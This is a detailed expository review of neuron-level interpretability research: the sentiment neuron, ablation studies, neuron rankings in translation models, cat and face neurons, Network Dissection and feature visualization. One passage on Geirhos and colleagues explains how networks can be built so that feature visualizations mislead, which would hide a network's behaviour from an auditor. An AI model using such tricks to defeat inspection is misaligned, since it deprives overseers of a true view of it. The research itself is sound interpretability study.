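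OpenAI also showed how the unit's value changed within a review. It moved sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and it also shifted at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence complaining that nearly everything good "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

### Why the result was surprising

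The researchers had chosen Amazon reviews because they wanted a model that represented sentiment well, which helps explain why the network learned something about it. They were surprised that so much of the information ended up in one interpretable unit, since the network was trained only to predict the next byte. An image classifier's training includes class labels, but the researchers introduced the classes "positive" and "negative" only after they had trained the language model.

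Knowing a review's sentiment helps the network predict the next letters. If a review has been scathing so far and the latest letters are "terri", the next ones are more likely to be "ble" than "fic". Radford and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the network came to represent sentiment. They call it an open question why the information was concentrated in one unit, but tentatively suggest that the LSTM's design contributed. Its gates act on each memory cell separately, which may favour storing a quantity in one cell instead of spreading it over many.

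OpenAI expected the sentiment neuron to reflect a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input. Later work also found sentiment represented in transformers, but *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) studied it as a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, rather than as a single neuron.

The network containing the sentiment neuron was trained on single bytes, from which it had to learn which sequences of letters form words. Leavitt and Morcos, who credit the neuron with influencing many later studies, incorrectly say that the network was trained on word prediction.

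### Holding the neuron at a fixed value

A language model can also generate text by repeatedly choosing the next character from its own predictions and feeding it back in. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1 while the model did this. At +1, the network produced reviews such as one that began "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about wasted money and broken products. Because they set the neuron's value directly, the result shows that later computation in the network responds to that value.

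The control was imperfect. All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. Radford and colleagues thought this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published a selection of samples but did not count how often the method worked.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) tested a network of the same design in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They had it generate 20 new reviews from each of 1,000 real Amazon reviews and 1,000 real Yelp reviews. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, judged whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. Holding the sentiment neuron at the value matching the original's sentiment raised the share of matching reviews from 63.2% to 70.7% for Amazon. For Yelp,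 the share was 71.0% without the intervention and 70.1% with it, a difference within the margin of error. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the neuron had a real but modest effect on sentiment for Amazon and no detectable effect for Yelp.

### Where the representation falls short

Radford and colleagues had already found limits on Yelp reviews in the original experiments. They trained classifiers on all 4,096 units with increasing numbers of labelled reviews. Accuracy levelled off after about ten examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. It reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used short sequences of words.

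They suggest several causes. Yelp reviewers write about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which matter little in product reviews. The network also seemed to rely mostly on the last few sentences of a long document, because it worked byte by byte and the classifier received only its final state. Finally, a linear classifier on fixed features eventually stops improving, while a network trained for the task can keep improving.

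On sentences from film reviews, by contrast, the same approach scored 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, beating the previous best of 90.2%. With only 11 labelled examples, it matched one earlier network trained on all 6,920 sentences. It was weaker outside reviews. Its ratings of how closely two image descriptions agreed in meaning had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, compared with 0.868 for the best rival listed. The experiments therefore don't establish that the sentiment neuron tracks favourable and unfavourable opinions outside review text.

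### What remains without the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that almost all the sentiment information was in one unit. Using the trained network that Radford and colleagues had released, they trained three classifiers on each of four review datasets. One used all 4,096 units, another used every unit except the sentiment neuron, and the third used only the sentiment neuron.

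| Dataset | All units | Sentiment neuron removed | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the Stanford data accuracy rose slightly, though by too little to mean much. The remaining 4,095 units were more accurate than the sentiment neuron on every dataset. The table also shows that the neuron comes closest to the full set of units on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim, where it is 0.8 points less accurate. On the other three datasets, which consist of short texts, it is less accurate by 3 points or more.

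The L1 penalty helps explain why Radford and colleagues got a different impression. If several units carry overlapping information, the penalty favors putting most of the weight on the strongest one and ignoring the rest. A classifier that relies on one unit therefore doesn't show that the others lack the information. The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% accuracy doesn't show this either, because adding units that duplicate the first one's information would not raise accuracy.

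Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A few other single units also came close to its accuracy. The network therefore doesn't store sentiment in one place, but the neuron was still exceptional, because it took around 100 randomly chosen units to match it. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the language model from scratch, a strongly predictive sentiment neuron appeared again, with its sign reversed.

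They also found a weakness in using the network's final state. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford data cut the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy on the long IMDB reviews held up with one extra word but fell to 50.30% with ten. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was still 89.13% accurate on the altered Stanford sentences. Its weights were also spread over more units, so the dominance of a single neuron depends partly on whether the classifier uses the final state or an average over the text.

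Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's input. Inside the language model, the neuron was still active at every step and could influence every other cell through the hidden state. Some of the information they found in the other units may therefore have come from it. Their experiment shows that a classifier can do without the neuron, but it doesn't show how well the language model would predict or write reviews if the neuron were switched off.

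### Ranking the neurons of translation models

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) studied LSTM models that translated between English and French or from German to English, and language models trained on the same texts. It ranked all of a model's neurons in two ways, rather than focusing on one striking neuron.

Their first method, linguistic correlation analysis, resembles the way Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron. They recorded every neuron's activation for each word of 20,000 sentences and trained a classifier to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech. They ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights. Besides the L1 penalty, they used a penalty on the squared weights, which tends to share weight among correlated neurons, to keep the classifier from picking one neuron from a group and dropping the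 rest.

The other method, cross-model correlation analysis, needs no labels. Dalvi and colleagues trained three models for the same task on different parts of the data. They scored each neuron in one model by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two, on the assumption that independently trained models will all develop the neurons that matter most.

Some highly ranked neurons were easy to interpret. One responded most to the names of months, although "presidential" was also among its top ten words. Another responded to negations such as "no", "not" and "neither". A third had high positive values for present-tense verbs like "supports" and strongly negative values for past-tense verbs. Months of the year depended mainly on a couple of neurons, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each involved several dozen.

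Dalvi and colleagues then switched off neurons inside the translation models. Switching off the top 50 in the cross-model ranking, or 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Switching off the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. The ranking used correlations between models, so these figures don't measure the effect of selectivity. Switching off neurons in order of their importance for part of speech or word meaning lowered quality less than switching off the top neurons in the cross-model ranking, but more than switching off the bottom ones.

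Leavitt and Morcos found it hard to reconcile Dalvi's results with those of Donnelly and Roegiest. Much of the conflict can be explained by whether the classifier was retrained after neurons were removed. In the English-to-French model, a classifier using all the neurons identified parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. When Dalvi and colleagues left this classifier unchanged, accuracy was 69.8% with only the top 10% of neurons and 15.8% with only the bottom 10%. When they trained a new classifier on each group, accuracy was 89.1% for the top 10% and 80.6% for the bottom 10%. The low-ranked neurons contained much of the information, but the original classifier gave them little weight. Donnelly and Roegiest always retrained, and removing a neuron does the least harm when the classifier is retrained.

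*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) points out that the field had no standard benchmark for comparing such rankings, and that researchers most often judged a ranking by training a classifier on the neurons it selected. The retraining results show that a classifier can do fairly well even with poorly ranked neurons, so this test is limited evidence that a ranking can be trusted.

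### Units for words and phrases

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, looked for selective neurons without deciding in advance what they might respond to. They used convolutional networks that process text character by character, some trained to classify texts and others to translate. They treated each channel as one unit, as in image networks, and measured its response to a sentence by averaging its activation over all positions.

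For each unit, they collected the ten training sentences that activated it most and split them into candidate phrases, words and parts of words. They then repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence ("the ball the ball the ball…"), fed this text to the network, and recorded the unit's response. The three candidates that produced the strongest responses became the unit's concepts. One unit in a translation model got "legal", "law" and "legislative". Another got "sure", "know" and "aware", which are similar in meaning but share almost no letters.

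To check the match, Na and colleagues adapted the selectivity index:

(μ₊ − μ₋) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

Here μ₊ is the unit's mean activation for text containing its concepts, and μ₋ is its mean for training sentences without them. Dividing by the range makes the measure work with negative activations and keeps it unchanged if all the activations shift by a constant. Selectivity was highest for the repeated text, as expected, because the researchers had chosen the concepts by the unit's response to that same text. Ordinary sentences containing the concepts, which are a fairer test, scored lower than the repeated text but still higher than random sentences.

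Many concepts had several units. In the last layer of a network that sorted news articles by topic, the number of units per concept correlated with how often the concept occurred in the training text (0.73) and with how much it affected the network's error (0.49). The network thus tended to have more units for common and useful concepts, which is a further reason to expect it to still represent a concept after losing one unit.

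Removing all the neurons that specialise in a class may impair a network's performance on that class. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) found that in LSTMs trained to assign labels, dropping an arbitrary neuron made little difference to overall accuracy, but dropping the neurons specialised for a label significantly reduced accuracy on that label.

Lists of top sentences can also suggest a concept that is too narrow. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of this literature, describes a neuron that researchers first identified with horse racing. When they generated new contexts to test it, they found that it responded to racing of any kind.

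## Selective neurons in image models, from the cat neuron to GoogLeNet

Years before the sentiment neuron, researchers had found neurons in image models that responded to things nobody had labelled for the network. A network trained on unlabelled video frames had a neuron for faces and another for cats, and a network trained only to name scenes had neurons for lamps and buildings. Researchers first found such neurons by searching a collection of pictures for the ones that activated a neuron most. They also learned to generate pictures that strongly activated a neuron, and in 2017 a team automated the labelling of neurons by comparing their activations with labelled pixels.

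### The face and cat neurons

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* whether a face detector could develop without labels. Part of their motivation was the conjecture in neuroscience that some brain cells, informally called "grandmother neurons", each respond to one person or category. They reasoned that if such a neuron could develop from unlabelled pictures, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

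They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels, and trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its training minimised

reconstruction error + λ · (total activity of the pooling neurons)

The first term makes the network keep the information it needs to rebuild the picture. The second, weighted by λ = 0.1, keeps most neurons inactive and tends to make each pooling neuron group similar features. The network had nine layers and 1 billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Unlike a convolutional network, it did not reuse the same weights across the picture, so here a "neuron" is a single unit at one location, not a feature map.

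Le and colleagues then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed assorted objects. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate. They ran similar tests for human bodies and cat faces.

| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
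| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron in the first layer after training | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

Someone who always answered "no" would be wrong on 35% of the pictures. The face neuron was wrong on 18%, roughly half as many. The cat neuron was clearly selective for cats but was a weak cat detector, since it was wrong on one picture in four, only 28% fewer than always answering "no".

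Le and colleagues chose the best neuron and threshold on the same pictures they used to measure its accuracy, which tends to inflate the result. The effect was probably small, because the same selection in the untrained network reached only 67.0% accuracy for faces. The face neuron also depended on the training data. When they removed every frame in which a standard face detector found a face and trained the network again, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter.

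The face neuron also kept responding to shifted, resized or rotated faces, although the tests used only ten pictures for each kind of change.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same design as AlexNet. One learned, using only scene labels, to sort 2.4 million pictures into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. The other learned ImageNet's 1,000 object classes.

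They first checked whether the scene network's predictions depended on objects. They took a correctly classified picture and removed one labelled object or surface at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The last version the network classified correctly still contained the bed in 87% of bedrooms, the bookcase in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries.

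To find out which part of a picture activated a neuron, they covered a square 11 pixels wide at about 5,000 different positions and recorded how the activation changed each time. In the last convolutional layer, after pooling, the neurons responded to a fairly compact region, about 72 pixels wide on average, although the network's design would allow 195.

Human raters then labelled each neuron's 60 top-activating examples and sorted the label into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Each set included three pictures that did not belong, to catch careless raters. In every layer, about 60% of the neurons had a precision above 0.75. The scene network had more neurons for objects than the ImageNet network, but fewer for parts of objects. This makes sense if networks learn to detect the components of what they classify, since scenes consist of objects and objects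 consist of parts.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, published a count for each layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, including only neurons whose descriptions other raters had accepted. As shares of all the neurons in a layer, the counts are:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Colour | Texture or material | Object part | Object | Scene | No accepted description |
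|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 38% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 41% |
| 2 | 256 | 18% | 21% | 0% | 9% | 2% | 51% |
| 3 | 384 | 11% | 17% | 3% | 28% | 4% | 36% |
| 4 | 384 | 5% | 21% | 4% | 33% | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 256 | 5% | 12% | 6% | 45% | 8% | 24% |

The share of object neurons rises at every layer, most sharply between the second and third. Even in the last layer, people did not agree on a description for about a quarter of the neurons.

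In the original study, Zhou and colleagues counted 141 object neurons among the 256 in the last convolutional layer. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each of the six preferring a different type of lamp. The number of neurons per object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scene pictures. The correlation was 0.84 with the number of scenes for which that object was the most informative clue. So the network's object neurons corresponded mainly to objects that helped with its task. (In the text networks of Na and colleagues, by contrast, frequency was the better predictor.)

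### Generating a picture for a neuron

A neuron's top-activating examples usually have several things in common, and it can be hard to tell which one matters. If they all show birds against the sky, the neuron might be responding to birds, to wings or to blue. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, suggested an alternative that they called activation maximization, which looks for the best possible input instead of the best one in a dataset:

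x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the list of pixel values, h(x) is the neuron's activation, and ‖x‖ is the vector length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The network's weights stay fixed. Without the limit on ‖x‖, one could keep raising the activation by making the pixel values more extreme.

For a neuron in the first layer, the answer is simple. Suppose there are only two pixels, the neuron's weights are 3 and 4, and the length must be 1. The best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a weighted sum of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. It is just the list of weights, scaled to the allowed length. Deeper neurons have no such shortcut, so Erhan and colleagues searched step by step:

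1. Start with a picture of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the neuron's activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the picture to the average length of the training pictures.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising by much.

Such a search can get stuck at a local maximum, so Erhan and colleagues started from nine noise patterns for each neuron, and were surprised that most led to roughly the same picture. They also fed each neuron's picture to the other neurons, and found that it mostly activated the neuron it was made for. But their networks had three hidden layers and took tiny pictures, either 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs.

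Le and colleagues used the same method on their face neuron and obtained a picture of a face. For large networks trained on photographs, the method often produced pictures that were hard to recognise. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues got clearer pictures in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) by combining several new regularizers, which here are terms or steps that push the picture towards looking natural.

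### The GoogLeNet pictures

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combined these techniques in *Feature Visualization* and applied them to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as InceptionV1. They usually maximised the activation of a whole channel rather than a single position in it. For neurons that respond to small patterns, this fills the image with repeated copies of the pattern.

Following the gradient alone produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in particular. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They don't fully understand the cause of the noise, but part of it seems to be that pooling layers, and filters that skip positions, create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

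One remedy is a frequency penalty. Frequency here means how rapidly brightness changes across a picture, so a clear sky has low frequencies and a fine checkerboard has high ones. A typical version maximises

activation − λ · (sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels)

Blurring the picture slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, because an edge is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels.

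Jitter avoids this problem. Before each step, the program shifts the picture by a small random number of pixels and may also rotate or resize it slightly. Noise that activates the neuron only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid stops working after the shift, so it fades from the picture. A wheel remains because it still activates the neuron after being moved.

The remaining technique stores the picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier representation), so the program adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that all frequencies would have equal energy. Low frequencies are much stronger in natural photographs, so after this scaling a step of a given size changes broad shapes far more than fine detail. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently favours it. They separated the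 colours in a similar way, since red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new representation only speeds up the search or also leads to different pictures.

Most of the published pictures were made with the Fourier representation and the random transformations, without an explicit frequency penalty. The program took 2,560 steps per picture. Each step included a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change in size of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

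Other researchers had used a second network, trained on photographs, to keep the picture realistic. This gives the most lifelike results, but one can't always tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or from the second network.

### From edges to objects, and then to collages

The Google Research blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression through GoogLeNet's layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts and objects. The paper's appendix shows every channel from layer 3a to layer 5b, so the progression is easy to check. Layers 3a and 3b show textures, which become more complex but stay local. Dog eyes and bookshelves appear in 4a, trees against the sky and something like a billiard ball detector in 4b, and wheels, palm trees, houses and dogs on leashes in 4c.

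After that the pictures get harder to interpret. Some neurons in 4d respond to several unrelated things. In 4e, one neuron responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, and another to both sombreros and satellite dishes, which look alike. Layer 5a still has fairly specific subjects, such as candles and traffic lights. In 5b, the last layer shown, the authors describe most pictures as nonsensical collages, and the neurons no longer seem to match particular ideas. So the easiest neurons to interpret are in the middle of the network, even though the later layers are closer to the class labels.

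This work is about feature selectivity. Olah and colleagues did not calculate a class selectivity index for any neuron, and one can't be calculated from the pictures. A picture of a wheel suggests that the neuron responds strongly to wheels, but the index depends on how the neuron's average activation varies across ImageNet's classes, such as cars, bicycles and tractors. The collages in 5b also don't show that class selectivity is low there, because a neuron could respond strongly to one class and still produce a picture that nobody can read.

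### The dog head that turned out to be fur

Even a clear picture can suggest the wrong thing, because the search usually ends at a single extreme example. Olah and colleagues dealt with this by generating several pictures at once and rewarding them for being different. For each picture, they computed a table of how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

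The table records the picture's textures and shapes without recording where they are. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these tables, added up over all pairs of pictures:

diversity = − sum over pairs (a, b) of cos(Gₐ, G_b)

The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and falls as they become less alike. The program then maximises the neuron's activation and the diversity term together.

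For neuron 143 in layer 4a, the ordinary method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes and downward-curving edges. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, but all still had fur. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. They checked this against photographs that activated it, one of which showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. The diversity term gave a more consistent result for a neuron in layer 5a, whose pictures showed different types of balls.

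The diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, to make the pictures differ, and it may blend types that a person would keep apart, such as soccer balls and golf balls. It also revealed some neurons with no single theme, including one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed a related method that searches for a batch of images that all activate a neuron strongly but are as distinct as possible. They used it to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response the same.

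### How far to trust generated pictures

In the test by Gale and colleagues described earlier, viewers agreed on a common subject for fewer than 5% of the hidden AlexNet neurons, which suggests that generated pictures are often hard to interpret. However, the researchers asked about objects, animals and places, so a neuron with a clear preference for fur might have counted as a failure.

A more serious problem is that a clear picture can misrepresent what a neuron responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks designed to produce misleading pictures. Suppose neuron F is useful to the network, and someone adds a neuron D that responds to the Mona Lisa. A small classifier inside the network detects whether the input is a photograph or a picture from the optimization process. It blocks D's signal for photographs and F's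 signal for generated pictures. A third neuron, A, receives whichever signal gets through. A responds to photographs exactly as F does, but generating a picture for A produces the Mona Lisa.

The trick works because generated pictures look unlike photographs, even early in the search. The built-in classifier told them apart with 99.49% accuracy, and adding it to GoogLeNet lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Geirhos and colleagues used a different method to make all 512 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy. Someone who wanted to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor could use either method.

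Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, because nobody had tampered with the GoogLeNet that Olah and colleagues studied. They used GoogLeNet's output neurons because each has a known class. If the network processes the picture generated for "crocodile" in the same way as a photograph of a crocodile, the two should activate similar neurons on the way through the network. The researchers scaled this similarity so that 1 was typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 was typical for photographs of different classes. The generated pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to the generated crocodile than to photographs of flowers, dogs or pizzas.

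This is good evidence that generated pictures reach the output neurons by an unusual route. It's less clear how much this matters for a neuron in layer 4a, since far fewer layers separate it from the pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues also searched for channels that output zero for every image in ImageNet's training set. They found 156 in ResNet-50 (0.69% of its channels), 433 in ResNet-152 (0.60%) and none in GoogLeNet. The pictures generated for these silent channels look as meaningful as any others, although the channels contribute nothing when the network classifies the training images. GoogLeNet's published pictures are therefore not misleading in this way, but the ResNet results show that a convincing picture is no evidence that the network uses the feature.

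They also proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, generated pictures can't reliably predict how a neuron will behave. Intuitively, finding the highest point of a function reveals little about its shape elsewhere. They think feature visualization could still be useful, and suggest designing networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable.

### Scoring neurons against labelled pixels

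Human labelling is too slow for networks with thousands of neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the raters with a dataset called Broden, which combines several collections of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. It has 1,197 concepts, including hundreds of objects as well as 47 textures and 11 colours, and Zhou and colleagues' conference slides give its size as 63,305 pictures. The method scores each neuron as follows:

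1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the neuron's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its picture and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked area with the pixels that have that label, adding up over the whole dataset:

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them)

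IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a neuron's marked area has 5,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 4,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both, the IoU for lamps is 1,000 / 8,000, or 0.125. The neuron gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. If the marked area and the concept are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the marked area shows the concept. Still, 0.04 is well above chance, since a marked area placed at random would score at most about 0.005 for any concept. Passing the cut-off therefore shows that a neuron is associated with lamps, but not that it reliably finds them. Some neurons score much higher. The best examples on Bau and colleagues' project page include a train neuron in ResNet-152 with an IoU of 0.293 and a dog neuron in GoogLeNet with 0.203.

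The activation threshold also affects which labels are possible. Since the marked area covers only 0.5% of positions, a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the marked area lies entirely inside it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that looser thresholds gave more neurons generic labels. Two neurons they had matched with paintings and horses were both relabeled as detectors of brown. They preferred the strict threshold because it brings out more specific preferences, though the specific and generic labels are both true of those two neurons.

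Among the neurons that people could interpret in an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

### Detectors by network, layer and training task

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two network architectures, each trained separately on objects and on scenes.

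| Network | Trained on | Object detectors | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (256 neurons in the layer) | ImageNet objects | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places scenes | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 (2,048 neurons in the layer) | ImageNet objects | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places scenes | 774 | 84 |

When trained on Places, ResNet has roughly ten times as many detectors as AlexNet, but it also has eight times as many neurons, so the share of neurons that are detectors rises only from 32% to 38%. The number of different objects detected only about doubles, so many of the additional detectors duplicate each other. Bau and colleagues ranked the networks by the number of different concepts detected, with ResNet first, then VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledged that this count may favour large networks.

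The training task also made a large difference. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising since its input had no colour. In another, trained to predict sounds from video frames, 48 of the 256 neurons were detectors, covering 21 concepts, according to MIT CSAIL's results page.

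Batch normalization considerably reduced the number of detectors without reducing accuracy. It also lowered class selectivity in the experiments of Morcos and colleagues, so it makes individual neurons less specialised by two quite different measures.

In MIT CSAIL's results for an AlexNet trained on scenes, the number of detectors rose only from 88 to 99 between an early and a late stage of training, while the number of concepts they covered rose from 29 to 61. Many of the early detectors responded to textures such as lines and grids. Some neurons changed their preference during training, including one that matched roads before it matched cars.

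What a neuron responds to can also change when a trained network learns a new task. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. The other 117 changed, including one that switched from white dogs to waterfalls. Of these, 96 switched to something with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 to a similar type of object. This suggests that visual resemblance predicts a neuron's new concept better than meaning does.

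Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, updated the method. They marked the top 1% of positions instead of 0.5%, and used a separate network that could label pixels with 1,825 concepts. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16, neurons matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, neurons matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25).

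Neuron 150 in a VGG-16 network responded to airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. The network had learned to recognize scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", but had no label for airplanes. The researchers tested the neuron on ImageNet, which the network had never been trained on, and a single threshold separated airplanes from other things with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, so guessing scores 50%. The neuron's informedness was therefore 0.71, somewhat below the 0.82 of AlexNet's Monarch butterfly neuron. Like the butterfly neuron, it is of limited use as a detector because the things it responds to are rare. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so if the neuron were equally accurate on both groups, about 99% of the pictures that passed the threshold would show something else.

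Bau, Zhu and colleagues also found concept neurons in a network trained without labels to generate pictures of kitchens. In its fifth layer, 19 neurons matched whole objects and 41 matched parts of objects, with several neurons each for concepts such as ovens and chairs. Such neurons were most common in the middle of the generator, whereas the classifier's object neurons were concentrated at the end. A neuron in a generator is part of the computation that draws an object. It can't be detecting the object, because the picture doesn't exist yet when the neuron becomes active.

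### What a single label leaves out

Network Dissection can only assign labels that exist in its dataset, Broden. Zhou, Bau and colleagues note that a neuron might respond to the corner of a room, for which Broden has no label. A neuron that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may also not count as a chair detector, because its activation covers so little of each chair. The method also misses any concept that several neurons represent together, because it scores neurons one at a time.

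The opposite error is a label that covers only part of what a neuron responds to. Neuron 759 in GoogLeNet's layer 4e is labeled "airplane" with a respectable IoU of 0.144, but it also responds to white ellipsoids. Neuron 225 in the same layer responds to both horses and dogs. The method keeps only the best-matching concept for each neuron, so readers would have to look at the images to notice the other responses. Gale and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in GoogLeNet, where a supposed bus detector had no buses among the 100 examples that activated it most.

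## Why researchers took up the approach

A neuron that responds to cats does not by itself explain how a network recognises cats. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, and papers on selective neurons usually left most of it implicit. Written out, it has four steps:

1. This neuron responds far more to class C than to other classes.
2. So it represents C.
3. So the network uses it to recognise C.
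4. So describing neurons one by one explains the network.

### What each step adds

Step 1 is a measurement. It holds only for the measure and pictures the researchers used, and it is wrong if the measure overstates selectivity.

Step 2 infers what a neuron represents from a difference in its activations. The neuron might be responding to something that often accompanies C, such as the grass behind an animal. It might also respond to C and to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron in a fully connected layer whose generated picture was a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the search started. Even if that neuron's average activation were highest for a dog breed, so that step 1 held, it would be misleading to say that the neuron represents the breed.

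Step 3 adds a claim about cause. Suppose a neuron outputs 2.0 for cats and 0 for everything else, but its weight in the cat output is 0.01. For a picture of a cat, it raises that output by only 0.02. Another neuron outputs 1.5 for cats and 1.0 for other pictures, so its selectivity index is only 0.2. If its weight is 3, it raises the cat output by 1.5 more for a cat than for anything else. The less selective neuron matters far more to the prediction. A network may also hold several copies of the same information, so it could lose any one of them without much harm.

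Neuroscientists face the same gap. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, which defends the idea that single brain cells can stand for concepts, points out that testing a cell with different stimuli reveals a correlation. That correlation is what the cell's response means to an outside observer, while inside the brain the cell's firing has effects by triggering other cells.

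Step 4 goes from single neurons to the whole network. It requires that most of the important neurons have clear descriptions and that these descriptions together explain what the network does. It fails if only a small minority of neurons have clear descriptions, or if much of the information lies in combinations of neurons.

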